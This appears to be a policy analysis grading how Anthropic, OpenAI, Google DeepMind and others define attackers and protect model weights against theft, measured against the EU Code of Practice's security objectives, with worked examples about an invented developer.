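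Anthropic dropped detailed standards for future models because it found fixed lists of controls too rigid. It would rather have developers make a strong argument that their models are safe. But a list of attackers is much less rigid than a list of controls, because it leaves the company free to change its methods. RAND's goals differ from its benchmarks in the same way. This difference gives Anthropic a reason to keep the list of attackers while dropping the list of controls.

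The main security goal in Anthropic's roadmap is to complete "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements by 1 July 2027. In October 2026 Anthropic added the physical security of data centres to this work because it had begun to build its own. The roadmap's goals are not hard commitments, and Anthropic may change them. It promises to report publicly on its progress and to try not to weaken a goal merely because it has failed to meet it.

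In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi objects that Anthropic promises to make a good argument for safety and then decides for itself what counts as one. Outside review partly answers this objection. Under version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic must give outside experts a nearly complete copy of its Risk Report, a regular account of its models' dangers and protections, when the report covers highly capable models and the public version has significant redactions. The reviewers publish their disagreements, but Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer still make the final decisions.

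A company's Security Goal for the Code may be in a different document from those graded below. Shortly before a California transparency law took effect in January 2026, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy. The compliance framework covers the protection of model weights, and it also covers cyber-attacks, for which the voluntary policy sets no threshold. The grades for Anthropic below apply only to the voluntary policy and the roadmap.

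### OpenAI's two frameworks

When the Code appeared, OpenAI's safety framework was the second version of its Preparedness Framework, from April 2025. In *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), the Future of Life Institute compared this framework and those of other companies with the Code's measures, and found that OpenAI's gave only illustrative examples of security controls, along with ways to assess whether safeguards work.

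The same comparison lists the protections OpenAI applied to GPT-5, which the company treated as highly capable in biology and chemistry. OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests, monitored use in real time with classifiers, took action against accounts, and used identifiers for API users, but none of these measures protects the weights from theft.

OpenAI has since written the *Frontier Governance Framework* for regulators. It serves as the public summary of OpenAI's framework under the Code and as the company's framework under the Californian law. OpenAI still uses the Preparedness Framework alongside it, including for practices that go beyond what the law requires.

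OpenAI's section on security lists measures under four headings taken almost word for word from Appendix 4 of the Code: protection of unreleased weights, hardening of interfaces, insider threats and security assurance. Measures for the remaining group, general security, appear only in a sentence about risks from networks, devices and personnel. The shared headings make OpenAI's measures easier to compare with the Code's objectives than Anthropic's are.

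OpenAI's section on security measures does not identify the outside attackers that the measures should stop. OpenAI's stated aim is to protect weights, training data and customer data from "unauthorized access, disclosure, or compromise". A company could adopt this aim even if it could stop only weak attackers. OpenAI also cites several international security standards, including ISO 27001, but certification under such a standard shows that a company manages security systematically, not which attackers it can stop.

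OpenAI does not link security to its risk tiers either. Its framework has three tiers for cyber-attack. A model in the lowest tier offers about as much help as public sources do, or some technical help with known methods. A model in the highest tier can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. The published security measures are the same for both tiers. OpenAI promises to adapt its controls as risks change, but gives no example of a control it would add for a more dangerous model.

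The framework's listed protections have the advantage of applying whether or not a model has reached a threshold. However, the framework is vague about who the attackers are. The unredacted version that the AI Office receives may be more specific.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind uses RAND's scale more directly than Anthropic or OpenAI does. Version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, recommends security levels generally aligned with SL2, SL3 and SL4. It links them to "critical capability levels", the points at which a model could cause severe harm without further protection. As the Future of Life Institute notes, Google does not specify the measures for each level, because it expects them to "evolve substantially".

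When a company cites a RAND security level, readers can look up which attackers that level covers. At SL4, they include states. Google has in effect adopted RAND's goals without its benchmarks, much as the third draft of the Code would have allowed. This approach is sensible, but it gives outsiders little to check. Two companies could both aim for SL3 with very different ideas of what it requires, and the phrase "generally aligned" leaves some room to fall short of it.

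The Institute's entries for the other two companies, Meta and xAI, do not cover theft, so they give no basis for grading either company on attackers. The entry for Meta's framework of July 2025 includes filters against misuse, limits on where people can use a model, and staged releases. Meta chooses among such measures according to a model's capabilities, the assessed risk and the plans for release. The entry for xAI's framework of August 2025 includes safety training, system prompts and filters, which, according to the entry, do not correspond to the company's risk thresholds. The comparison does not include Microsoft, Amazon or Mistral.

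The table below grades the other three companies on how well they identify the attackers they say they defend against. A dash means the Institute's comparison has no information on this.

| Document | Attackers in scope | Attackers out of scope | RAND level | Trigger for stronger security | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (May 2025) | Non-state groups, most employees, broad state campaigns | States that target Anthropic, about ten elite groups, insiders with access to weights | None claimed | Help with weapons, or automated AI research | Partial |
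| Anthropic, version 3.4 and roadmap (July and October 2026) | "Most attackers" | None named | SL4, for the industry only | Help with chemical or biological weapons, or automated AI research | Vague |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | — | — | — | A capability threshold | Vague |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Insiders; no outsiders named | None named | None | None | Vague |
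| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 (September 2025) | Those that SL2 to SL4 cover | The top-priority operations of states, by implication | SL2 to SL4 | Critical capability levels | Partial |

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy comes closest to meeting the Code's Measure 6.1, which requires a security goal that covers insiders, but it left out the employees best placed to take the weights. Readers of the current policy can work out what Anthropic probably means by "most attackers" only if they also know version 2.2.

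### Security that starts at a threshold

Measure 6.2 allows a signatory to phase in its protections as a model's capabilities grow, and Anthropic and Google both do this. The approach makes sense because strong security is expensive and slows research, and few people would gain much from stealing a weak model. But if a company discovers too late that a model has crossed a capability threshold, the model may have gone without the protections it needed.

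Security added after a theft does nothing about the stolen copy of the weights, which the thief can keep improving. Safety filters still do some good when added late, since they apply to every request from then on.

Suppose Alder, the invented developer from the earlier sections, promises stronger security for any model that scores 70 or more on a biology test. Its new model scores 62, so Alder keeps it under baseline security, and a criminal group steals it a month later. Over the next year, researchers publish better ways to fine-tune models, and the group uses them to raise its copy's score to 72. The group now has a model above the threshold, even though Alder kept its promise. If Alder had set the threshold at 60 to leave room for such improvements, it would have strengthened its security before the theft.

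Anthropic allowed for this problem in version 2.2. When it tested whether a model was far enough below a threshold, it left a margin for the chance that someone would steal the model in the following months and improve it. It also tested versions without safety training, since a thief could remove that training. Anthropic required a full assessment whenever a model's effective compute, a measure that combines computing power and better algorithms, had grown fourfold, or after six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements. It aimed to finish each assessment within about a month.

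Google sets "alert thresholds" below its critical capability levels as an early warning. According to the Future of Life Institute, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for help with cyber-attacks, but none of the critical levels listed for weapons, cyber-attack or machine learning research. Google responded by testing more often and speeding up its work on protections. If Google's recommended security levels apply only once a model reaches a critical level, none yet applied to Gemini 2.5 Pro.

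That would leave a gap between such frameworks and the Code. The Act presumes systemic risk from training computation, so a model can fall under the Code long before it reaches a company's own threshold. In 2025 Anthropic promised ASL-2 security for such models, which protects against opportunistic attackers, while Google's commitment would depend on what it does below its first critical level. Phasing may justify weaker protection for these models, but not a Security Goal that omits them.

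The Code also refers to "expected" capabilities, so a signatory should not wait for test results before it prepares. Anthropic's early use of ASL-3 is an example. Preparation can take a long time. In May 2026, Anthropic set July 2027, 14 months away, as the date for its broad programme of security improvements. A company that started such work only after a model crossed a threshold might release several stronger models before finishing.

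### The threshold Anthropic met in November 2026

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is the most recent test of this kind of promise. On 10 November 2026, the company announced in an amendment to the prospectus for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic based this determination on what it expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it has observed in current models.

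Under version 3.4, the threshold is met if models can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It would also be met if Anthropic were to "observe or expect" AI progress at double the earlier rate, largely because of automated research, with further acceleration likely. Anthropic illustrates the doubling with a year in which computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold, for a ninefold gain overall. At double the rate, the gain over a year would be 81-fold (9 × 9).

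In version 2.2, the most similar threshold was a model's ability to cause "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress. Once a model crossed it, Anthropic would have had to provide at least ASL-4 security, which would protect against theft by states, and Anthropic thought that even more might be necessary. The comparison is not exact, because the old threshold applied to a single model. The day before the filing, Anthropic judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the new threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. It might have reached the same conclusion under the old threshold.

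Version 3.4 sets different duties for the threshold. Anthropic must complete ambitious research projects on security. It must also keep central records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for threats from outsiders, employees or the models themselves. Finally, it must assess its models' behaviour systematically, test its own safeguards against misuse, and publish Risk Reports that at least one outside expert reviews.

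Anthropic had finished part of this work by 10 November. In October it reported that it had broadly achieved the aims of its research projects and completed its work on internal testing of safeguards. The central records were due by 1 January 2027, and the broad programme of improvements six months later. Anthropic had thought it plausible that AI would dramatically accelerate research "as soon as early 2027", and expected to have met most of its goals by then.

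The November statement therefore came with security work but no obligation to stop any particular attacker. SL4 remained a recommendation. Anthropic told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold, and Zinner found no separate announcement in its newsroom or on its policy page.

SL4 could become binding on Anthropic if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparably capable model. It must then delay development until it can make a strong safety argument in line with its industry recommendations. If all its relevant competitors can make such arguments, it must match their overall protection or delay development. Anthropic warns that it will often lack the information to tell whether either case applies. With several companies close to the frontier, the first case looks unlikely, and the second would require all of them to have strong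 protections.

The Code may require more than Anthropic's own policy does. A signatory's Security Goal must take account of the capabilities it expects, and Anthropic has told investors what capabilities it expects. It has also written that the world's best-resourced attackers may at some point target it. If Anthropic has left states out of its Security Goal, the AI Office could reasonably ask why.

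The episode also shows that a company may be late to recognise that it has crossed a threshold. Zinner reports that METR, which had access to the unredacted version of Anthropic's August risk report, calculated that the report's figures implied progress had already sped up by a factor of 1.97, just short of a doubling. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. If it had, almost four months passed before the announcement. The words "or expect" help because they let Anthropic act before the evidence is complete.

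### Can a company stop a state on its own?

Anthropic makes two arguments against a binding commitment to stop state attackers. Anthropic (2026) argued in its announcement of version 3.0 that a single company might be unable to put the strongest protections in place, citing RAND's finding that no company could yet reach SL5. The policy itself adds that if one developer paused to improve its protections while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its influence and its ability to do safety research.

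RAND's finding does not fully support Anthropic's position because it concerns only SL5, the highest level. The minimum in version 2.2 was protection against state-level attackers in general, and Anthropic now recommends SL4 to the industry. A company that falls short of SL5 can still stop many of the operations that states run. RAND expected SL4 to be hard to reach, which does not mean it is impossible.

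In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks, which have no connection to the outside world, would be feasible within one or two years, and it postponed research on them to work on more ordinary improvements. But by October it had built prototype environments with extreme security and run real workloads in them to measure how much the security reduced productivity. It had begun to put some of the controls into production, and planned to move systems that run trained models into isolated environments soon.

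So a single company can get further than Anthropic expected in May. But the prototypes did not include equally strong physical security, and it is easier to run a finished model in isolation than to do research in isolation. Researchers work on a model for months before it is finished, and a state could steal it during that time.

The argument about competition is stronger, though it does not depend on whether SL4 is possible. States, like criminal gangs, can target the least protected of several equally capable models, so a developer that tightens its security alone may fall behind without making the world much safer. This supports a common rule, which Anthropic calls for, preferably enforced by outside bodies. But it is a poor reason for a company with the best model to hold back on security, because a state would gain less from stealing any other model. Anthropic accepts this in principle,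 since its policy requires it to delay if it has a clear lead.

Its recommendations also allow for lower security if governments cooperate. If a credible safety regime covered the whole industry, states bound by it would no longer count as threats to other members' weights, and a company might need to guard only against states outside it. No such regime exists, so this exception does not yet reduce the number of attackers a company should plan for.

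Measure 6.1 lets a signatory address state attackers without guaranteeing protection against them. It could commit to stopping organised criminals now, name state operations as attackers it expects, and set dates for the measures it would need against them. Until those measures were in place, it would have to explain why the remaining risk is acceptable, as Commitment 6 requires. If it could not, it would have a reason to delay the model, even if stopping a state is difficult, because the Code makes no exception for protections that are too hard for one company to build alone.

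## Protecting weights in storage, in transit and in use

In most thefts of weights over a network, the attacker first gets into the developer's network and then reaches a machine that holds a readable copy. Appendix 4.1 of the Code deals mainly with the first step and Appendix 4.2 with the second.

### Getting into the network

Appendix 4.1 is most detailed on network access. Besides strong passwords and multi-factor authentication, Samwald and colleagues list limits on sharing accounts and devices, and 802.1x, a standard for authenticating devices before they can use the network. This prevents a visitor from connecting a laptop through a meeting-room socket, but it doesn't stop an attacker who has taken over an employee's laptop, because that laptop is already allowed on the network.

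Multi-factor authentication is weaker when the second factor is a code, because a fake login page can pass an employee's password and code to the real site within seconds. A physical security key prevents this because it works only at the real site's address. Anthropic reported in May 2025 that it uses such keys.

The other three measures are limited because phishing filters can miss well-written messages, a policy on USB sticks works only if people follow it, and updates fix only known flaws. As a second barrier, Anthropic lets only approved programs run on its devices, which blocks less sophisticated malware whether it arrives by email or on a USB stick. In October 2024 Anthropic also planned to restrict devices that fall behind on critical updates, though it called the plan non-binding.

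Anthropic's commitments match the objective on network access and partly match the other three. OpenAI's single sentence on general security is vague on all four.

### From the training cluster to a rented server

Suppose Alder, the invented developer from the earlier sections, trains a model in its own data centre and serves European customers from servers it rents from a cloud company. The weights take up one terabyte.

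During training, thousands of chips hold the weights in working memory and repeatedly update them. Every few hours the cluster saves a checkpoint, a snapshot that lets Alder resume training after a crash. A late checkpoint is worth almost as much to a thief as the finished model, so Alder has many valuable copies before the model is finished. When training ends, Alder moves the final version to long-term storage and sends a copy to the cloud company. The rented servers load that copy into memory whenever they start.

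If Alder uses every measure listed in Appendix 4.2 except confidential computing, the weights pass through these states:

| Step | State of the weights | Objectives that apply | Who controls the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Readable, in the chips' memory | Protection in use; physical access | Alder |
| Checkpoints and long-term storage | Encrypted, on disks | Registry; copying; encryption; physical access | Alder |
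| Transfer to the cloud | Encrypted, on a network | Encryption | Network operators |
| Storage in the cloud | Encrypted, on disks | Registry; copying; encryption; physical access | The cloud company |
| Loading | Decrypted into memory | Temporary storage; physical access | The cloud company |
| Answering customers | Readable, in the chips' memory | Protection in use; physical access | The cloud company |

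In the last two steps, a machine owned by another company has to be able to read the weights. Encrypting disks and network traffic doesn't protect the weights while they are readable on that machine.

### Keeping track of copies

The first objective in Appendix 4.2 is to account for all stored copies of the weights through a secure registry of the devices and locations that hold them. Alder's storage system could add a registry entry whenever it creates a copy, listing the device, its location, the person responsible and a deletion date.

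A registry helps Alder find forgotten copies of its weights, though it does not block a thief. A researcher might put a checkpoint on a test server for one experiment and leave it there for eight months while the server's software goes out of date. An attacker would much rather break into that server than the main storage.

People may forget to enter copies in the registry, so Alder needs to scan its machines for large files that look like weights and compare the results with the list. Alder also has to decide which copies count as stored. Rented servers often keep a copy on a local disk so that they can restart faster, and a registry that omits those disks could miss most of the copies.

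The second objective is to prevent unauthorised copying of weights to unmanaged devices, meaning devices the company does not administer, such as a personal laptop or a thief's server. The listed measure is to manage access on every device that stores weights, with an alert when someone copies them to an unmanaged device.

Alder's one terabyte of weights is 8 trillion bits, so a connection that carries 10 billion bits a second can move them in 800 seconds, a little over 13 minutes. That may not be enough time for a member of the security team to read an alert, understand it and cut the connection. Because the objective calls for prevention, Alder would do better to block such transfers automatically.

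A thief who already controls a managed device, such as an employee's laptop, can also avoid the alert by copying the weights to that device and then sending them out in small pieces. The Code's next group of measures includes limits on outgoing data, which make this much slower.

### Encryption and its keys

The third objective is to prevent unauthorised access to weights in transit and at rest. The listed measure is to encrypt the weights with at least 256-bit security and store the keys on a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip inside a computer.

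A 256-bit encryption key has about 10^77 possible values. A machine that tried a billion billion keys every second would need more than 10^51 years to try them all. Guessing the key to well-encrypted weights is therefore impractical, so thieves try to steal the key or wait until the owner decrypts the file.

Encryption works well against someone who steals a disk, buys a discarded one or taps a cable between two buildings. It does much less against an intruder who has taken over a legitimate account, because many storage systems automatically decrypt files for any account with permission to read them. The intruder then receives a readable copy without needing the key.

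A TPM protects the key by tying it to one machine in a known state:

1. The chip encrypts ("seals") the key so that only that chip can recover it.
2. As the machine starts, it computes a fingerprint of each piece of software before running it. The chip combines each fingerprint with a running value: new value = H(old value, fingerprint), where H is a function that nobody can practically reverse.
3. The chip releases the key only if the final value matches the one that Alder approved.

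A thief who moves the disk to another computer cannot get the key, because the chip is still in the original one. If the thief instead starts the original computer with different software, the final value changes and the chip does not release the key. But once the machine has started normally, the key is in use, and an attacker who breaks in can read whatever the machine can read.

TPMs are also awkward for a developer with thousands of servers, since each chip protects keys for only one machine. Large companies usually keep their most important keys in central hardware security modules, tamper-resistant devices that serve many machines. The Code allows substitutes, and these modules look like a reasonable one.

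The fourth objective, on temporary storage, is that the signatory should decrypt weights only for legitimate use and only into non-persistent memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off. Someone who removes a server's disk then finds nothing readable on it. Decrypted weights usually reach the disk by accident. Many systems write a program's memory to disk when it crashes, so that engineers can find the fault, and a machine that runs short of memory may move some of its contents to disk. Alder has to turn both features off or encrypt what they write.

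Weights in transit also depend on public-key cryptography, which the two ends use to agree on an encryption key before the transfer starts. In *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December 2026, the two companies announced that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms but wrote that the weaknesses do not affect the newer US post-quantum standards. If the weaknesses affect a common key-exchange method, anyone who recorded a transfer of weights that used it might later recover the key and decrypt the weights, despite the 256-bit encryption.

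### Confidential computing

The fifth objective is to prevent unauthorised access while the model runs. Ordinary encryption cannot do this because a chip has to decrypt the weights to calculate with them. The listed measure is confidential computing "as appropriate", using trusted execution environments, which are areas of a processor whose contents the rest of the machine cannot read.

On Alder's rented servers it would work like this:

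1. The server creates the protected environment and loads Alder's software into it.
2. The hardware computes a fingerprint of that software and signs it with a secret key that the chip's manufacturer vouches for. This signed statement is called an attestation.
3. Alder's key server, in its own building, checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved software.
4. If both are correct, the key server sends the decryption key over a channel that ends inside the protected environment.
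5. The server decrypts the weights there and starts answering customers.

The cloud company's administrators can still switch the server off, but they should not be able to read the weights or replace Alder's software without Alder noticing. This is the only one of the six measures in Appendix 4.2 that is designed to protect weights from the people who run the server.

It has three main weaknesses. Attestation proves which software is running but not that it is free of flaws, so a bug in Alder's approved program could still leak the weights. Alder also has to trust the chip's manufacturer. And someone with physical access to the hardware may be able to defeat the protection. In October 2025, university researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that needs less than $1,000 of equipment. They put a device between a server's processor and its memory and recovered secret keys from protected Intel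 and AMD systems. With Intel's attestation keys, they could make an unprotected machine pass as a protected one. Intel and AMD treat such physical attacks as outside what the technology is designed to stop.

In 2026, confidential computing is more mature for small models than for frontier models. Nvidia has built it into its data-centre GPUs, the chips that run most large models, since the H100 of 2022, and cloud companies rent out servers that use it. A small model that fits on one of these servers is fairly easy to protect. A frontier model is spread over many GPUs that constantly exchange data, so the protection has to cover every chip and every link between them. In January 2026, Nvidia announced that its Vera Rubin system would be the first to extend confidential computing across a whole rack of 72 GPUs.

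Training is even harder to protect, because a run can use tens of thousands of GPUs in many racks, and engineers often change its software and need to inspect it when something goes wrong. A developer could plausibly protect a finished model on rented racks today, but protecting a whole frontier training run this way still seems to need more development.

In October 2026, Anthropic reported a prototype that runs on its live service and checks that outputs come from a specific set of weights. While building it, the company began signing all of its internal token traffic (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), which caught one extremely rare and harmless fault. Such checks can detect that someone has replaced or altered a model, but not that someone has copied it, because copying leaves the original's outputs unchanged.

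### Physical access and rented data centres

The sixth objective is to prevent unauthorised physical access to the systems that host weights. A signatory should restrict access to data centres and other sensitive workplaces to the people it needs there, and regularly inspect these sites for intruders and unauthorised devices. These measures work against burglars, hidden recording devices and tampering like that in TEE.fail, but less well against a technician who has a good reason to be on site.

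Confidential computing and physical security depend on each other, because confidential computing keeps out an administrator who works through software, while physical security keeps out someone who would attach a probe to the hardware. A developer that rents its servers can set up confidential computing but has to rely on the cloud company for most of the physical security.

In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (November 2025), Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued that Anthropic was probably breaking its own policy, which at the time promised protection against corporate espionage teams. He reasoned that a developer's weights are at most as secure as its cloud providers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offered Anthropic's models from their data centres, which suggests that copies of the weights were in many of their buildings. A senior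 executive at one of these companies could order a team to take a copy, and the team could alter access logs or redirect a new copy to a different machine. Habryka thinks a competent team with unlimited physical access could get the weights out of a server's memory without much difficulty.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company extends its ASL-3 protections to every environment where it deploys models, including clouds, but he could not discuss particular partners. Another Anthropic employee replied that the scenario fell outside the policy, which since May 2025 had excluded "sophisticated insiders", meaning insiders who have or can request access to systems that process weights.

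Habryka and the employee disagreed about who counts as an insider. Habryka thought the word meant Anthropic's own staff and perhaps its contractors. The employee thought it covered anyone with authorised access, and that few people at partner companies had such access. Habryka pointed out that the policy referred to access to the *systems*, which he estimated would include 2,000 to 3,000 people, where he and others had assumed 50 to 100. Habryka's reading fits the policy's text better, because the list of attackers referred to "internal employees". The employee said he would push for clearer wording. Version 3.0 dropped the list of attackers, so readers can no longer tell from the policy whether a cloud company's staff are in scope.

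A bribed technician, or a criminal who has taken over a cloud administrator's account, seems a more plausible threat than theft ordered by an executive, and could use some of the same access. Habryka himself estimated about a 6% chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year, and compared the fallout to Volkswagen's emissions scandal.

The Code leaves less room for this dispute. Its sixth objective covers "systems hosting model parameters" regardless of who owns them, so a signatory cannot exclude a rented data centre by calling the people inside it insiders. The signatory must get the protection from the cloud company, through a contract or technology, and explain to the AI Office how it did so.

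Anthropic has published two sets of terms for its partners. In May 2025 it required partners that host its models to have "equivalent security controls" and listed nine, including multi-factor authentication, audit logs, logical separation and penetration tests. The list was not exhaustive, but it left out encryption, confidential computing and physical security. The second set, which is broader, was on the Transparency Hub, a website where Anthropic reports on its voluntary commitments, in July 2026. It required vendors that host Anthropic's data or infrastructure to have a documented security programme, independent audits and recognised certifications. Almost any large cloud company would already meet these terms, so readers can learn little from them about how a vendor protects weights.

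OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework mentions the "hosting infrastructure" but does not distinguish between its own buildings and those it rents.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have promised

The next table gives OpenAI's and Anthropic's grades on the six objectives in Appendix 4.2 and quotes the text each grade is based on. The OpenAI quotations come from its Frontier Governance Framework. The Anthropic quotations come from its May 2025 report on ASL-3, which reprints the company's baseline standard, and from its October 2026 roadmap.

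| Objective | OpenAI | Grade | Anthropic | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account for all copies | No statement | Silent | "regulate weight copies on company networks" | Partial |
| Prevent copying to unmanaged devices | "continuous monitoring, and access controls" | Partial | "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" (limits on outgoing data) | Partial |
| Protect weights in transport and at rest | "encryption (at rest and in transit)" | Match | "disk encryption" | Partial |
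| Protect weights in temporary storage | No statement | Silent | No statement | — |
| Protect weights in use | No statement | Silent | "plan to deploy inference systems in isolated environments" | Vague |
| Prevent physical access | "access controls and inspections" | Match | "layered office security, monitoring, and guest management" | Partial |

Anthropic also covers weight security in its Frontier Compliance Framework and in about two pages of its first Risk Report, from February 2026, so the dash does not mean "silent". Either document could raise any of Anthropic's grades.

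OpenAI's encryption commitment counts as a match with the Code's objective because it is a plain statement about model weights that an auditor could check, and it covers both storage and transfer. But OpenAI does not give a key length or say where it keeps the keys, so a company that stored its keys beside the encrypted files could truthfully make the same statement.

Anthropic is rated partial on encryption because its baseline standard and ASL-3 report don't specify that weights are encrypted whenever they move. The standard includes disk encryption, and the report lists "encryption" among its network measures. Anthropic is also rated partial on physical access because it focuses on offices. The physical attacks it analysed in May 2025 were office break-ins and the coercion of employees, and it treated attacks on cloud providers as a supply-chain problem.

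Anthropic's stronger statements are about copying. Its baseline standard restricts storage to approved systems, and under ASL-3 anyone who needs access to the weights must get a second person's approval. These measures and the limits on outgoing data could together achieve the second objective without the listed alerts. But Anthropic called the limits preliminary and expected them to become strict enough to make theft very difficult only "over time".

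OpenAI writes that weights "are protected", which describes what it does now but does not commit it to continuing. It does commit to publishing material changes to its framework, with its reasons, within 30 days, so outsiders would at least see if OpenAI removed the sentence on encryption.

Anthropic uses all three forms. In May 2025 it wrote that it had implemented more than 100 new controls, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to maintaining "equally or more robust measures over time". That commitment makes Anthropic's 2025 description more binding than OpenAI's, even where OpenAI's wording is clearer.

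Anthropic's "we will" statements are weaker. In October 2024 it planned to sweep its premises regularly for intruders and listening devices, but the plan was not binding. It aims to meet its goals for the physical security of its own data centres by July 2027. It is building those data centres and moving to "bare-metal" servers, which a customer controls without the cloud company's software in between. Both changes make it less dependent on other companies but responsible for more of the protection. If the data centres open before the security work is finished, the weights could spend months in buildings that do not yet meet the goals.

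In May 2025 Anthropic wrote that it "may be necessary" to eventually confine model weights to isolated networks. Such networks are now planned, at least for systems that run trained models. Isolation could replace confidential computing if it keeps out everyone except authorised staff. On a rented server, it would also have to keep out the server's owner.

OpenAI's public commitments have improved more than Anthropic's since the Code appeared. The illustrative examples in OpenAI's April 2025 framework would have been vague on all six objectives. Its commitments now match two of them, under headings borrowed from the Code, which may well have prompted the change. Anthropic had published most of the detail in its commitments two months before the Code, and has since added mainly goals.

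Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework named RAND levels without specifying measures, so it too was vague on all six. It may have become more specific since. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks as the legal deadlines approached, so grades based on their 2025 texts would be out of date. Meta, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral have no grades on these objectives, but they may still have made commitments on them.

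### The words "as appropriate"

Appendix 4.2 of the Code qualifies two listed measures, encryption and confidential computing, with "as appropriate". The wording on encryption is especially awkward. Weights must be "always encrypted during transportation and storage as appropriate", which can be read as requiring encryption in every case or only where appropriate.

The qualification applies only to the measures, so the objectives still hold. If Alder decides that confidential computing is not appropriate for its training cluster, it still has to prevent unauthorised access to the weights during training by other means, such as owning the building, admitting few people and isolating the network.

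Outsiders cannot easily tell a developer that uses a security measure from one that has rejected it. Suppose Alder uses confidential computing on every rented server, while a competitor has decided that it would cost too much and has put nothing in its place. Both can state that they follow Appendix 4.2, and neither has to publish its reasons. If the competitor's framework does not mention confidential computing, readers cannot know whether the company rejected the measure, uses it without saying so or never considered it. The same explanations are possible for OpenAI, which says nothing about the fifth objective. In its framework, OpenAI also promises "appropriate security mitigations", and readers cannot check how it decides what is appropriate.

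The AI Office is better placed than the public because it receives the Model Reports. It can ask why a measure was inappropriate and compare several companies' answers. A developer could give the public most of the same benefit by publishing one sentence, for example that it uses confidential computing on rented servers but not in its own training cluster. This would reveal little that a capable attacker could not guess.

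What counts as appropriate should also change as the technology improves. In July 2025, a developer could reasonably argue that confidential computing was not ready for its largest models. It can still argue this for training, but the argument gets weaker for finished models on rented servers as rack-scale hardware becomes available. Rented servers are also where the developer has the least control over who can reach the weights.

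## Limiting access to weights through software

A model is useful only while programs can read its weights. The software that answers customers reads them for every request, and training code, testing tools and backup systems also read them. Engineers need access when something fails, and researchers who study a model's internals often read the weights directly. Each of these routes is an interface, and an attacker who takes one over gets whatever access it already has, even when encryption or confidential computing protects the weights.

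The four objectives in Appendix 4.3 of *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) apply to these interfaces. The first is to prevent unnecessary access. The other three are only to reduce the risks of flaws and leaks in the software, exfiltration, and misuse by insiders or through compromised accounts.

### Who and what may reach the weights

Under the first objective, a signatory should authorise only the people and software that need the weights, enforce this with multi-factor authentication, and review these authorisations at least every six months.

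Suppose Alder, the invented developer, checks its list on 1 January and gives a researcher access the next day for a one-month project. The researcher then changes teams, and nobody removes the permission. It can stay in place until the next check in July, so an attacker who takes over the account in May can use it. The six-month rule limits how long a forgotten permission lasts, but a theft may take only minutes or hours.

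Programs cannot use multi-factor authentication because they cannot touch a security key. Alder therefore needs another way to recognise approved software, such as a digital signature that a server checks before it releases the weights. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) goes further. This draft, from a non-profit task force that works with security staff from frontier laboratories, would keep the weights in isolated "weight enclaves" that run only tested and signed code. It would also ban interactive coding there, so researchers could no longer type a command and immediately see its effect on the model, which is how much research on models is now done.

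Under the second objective, a security team should thoroughly review any software that can access the weights, "and/or" the signatory should run automated reviews at least as strict as the strictest it uses for other sensitive code. A signatory can therefore rely on automated review alone, and if its automated reviews of other sensitive code are lax, the standard it must meet is low.

The third objective is to harden the interfaces, for example by limiting the rate of output. The fourth is to limit the number of people with "non-hardened" access. An employee who can copy the weights file has non-hardened access, unlike one who can only send the model questions through a rate-limited program. The Code sets no maximum, whereas RAND's SL3 list allows 50 people.

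### A second person's approval

Anthropic limits people's access to weights mainly through two-party control. According to its May 2025 report, an employee who needs the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically.

Making access expire may matter as much as requiring a second person. If 40 Alder employees have permanent access, an attacker can use any of their accounts at any hour, a total of 6,720 account-hours a week (40 × 168). If Alder instead grants access for four hours at a time and makes ten grants a week, the total falls to 40 account-hours (10 × 4).

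As with code changes, a second approval adds little protection if the approver is not paying attention, and two dishonest colleagues can approve each other's requests. NIST suggests rotating the approvers to make collusion harder. Thiergart and colleagues also want the requirement enforced technically, for example by splitting a secret so that neither person can use it alone.

Anthropic was still "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" to its controls in May 2025. It did not say how many there were or whether any applied to two-party control.

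OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework lists multi-party approval as an example of its access controls for weights, along with multi-factor authentication and detailed logging. It does not specify which actions need approval, how many people must agree or when permission expires. It also says that the granting of access "may be monitored and logged", so it is unclear whether OpenAI does this.

### How the companies compare

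| Objective | OpenAI | Grade | Anthropic | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent unnecessary access | Authorised personnel only, with "regular review" | Partial | Second approval, stated reason, automatic expiry | Partial |
| Reduce flaws and leaks in the software | Vulnerability scanning, not tied to this software | Vague | Additional review of some code changes | Partial |
| Reduce the risk of exfiltration | "Access is rate limited" | Match | Preliminary limits on outgoing data | Match |
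| Reduce the risk from insiders and compromised accounts | Multi-party approval, with no stated scope | Partial | Second approval for any employee who needs the weights | Match |

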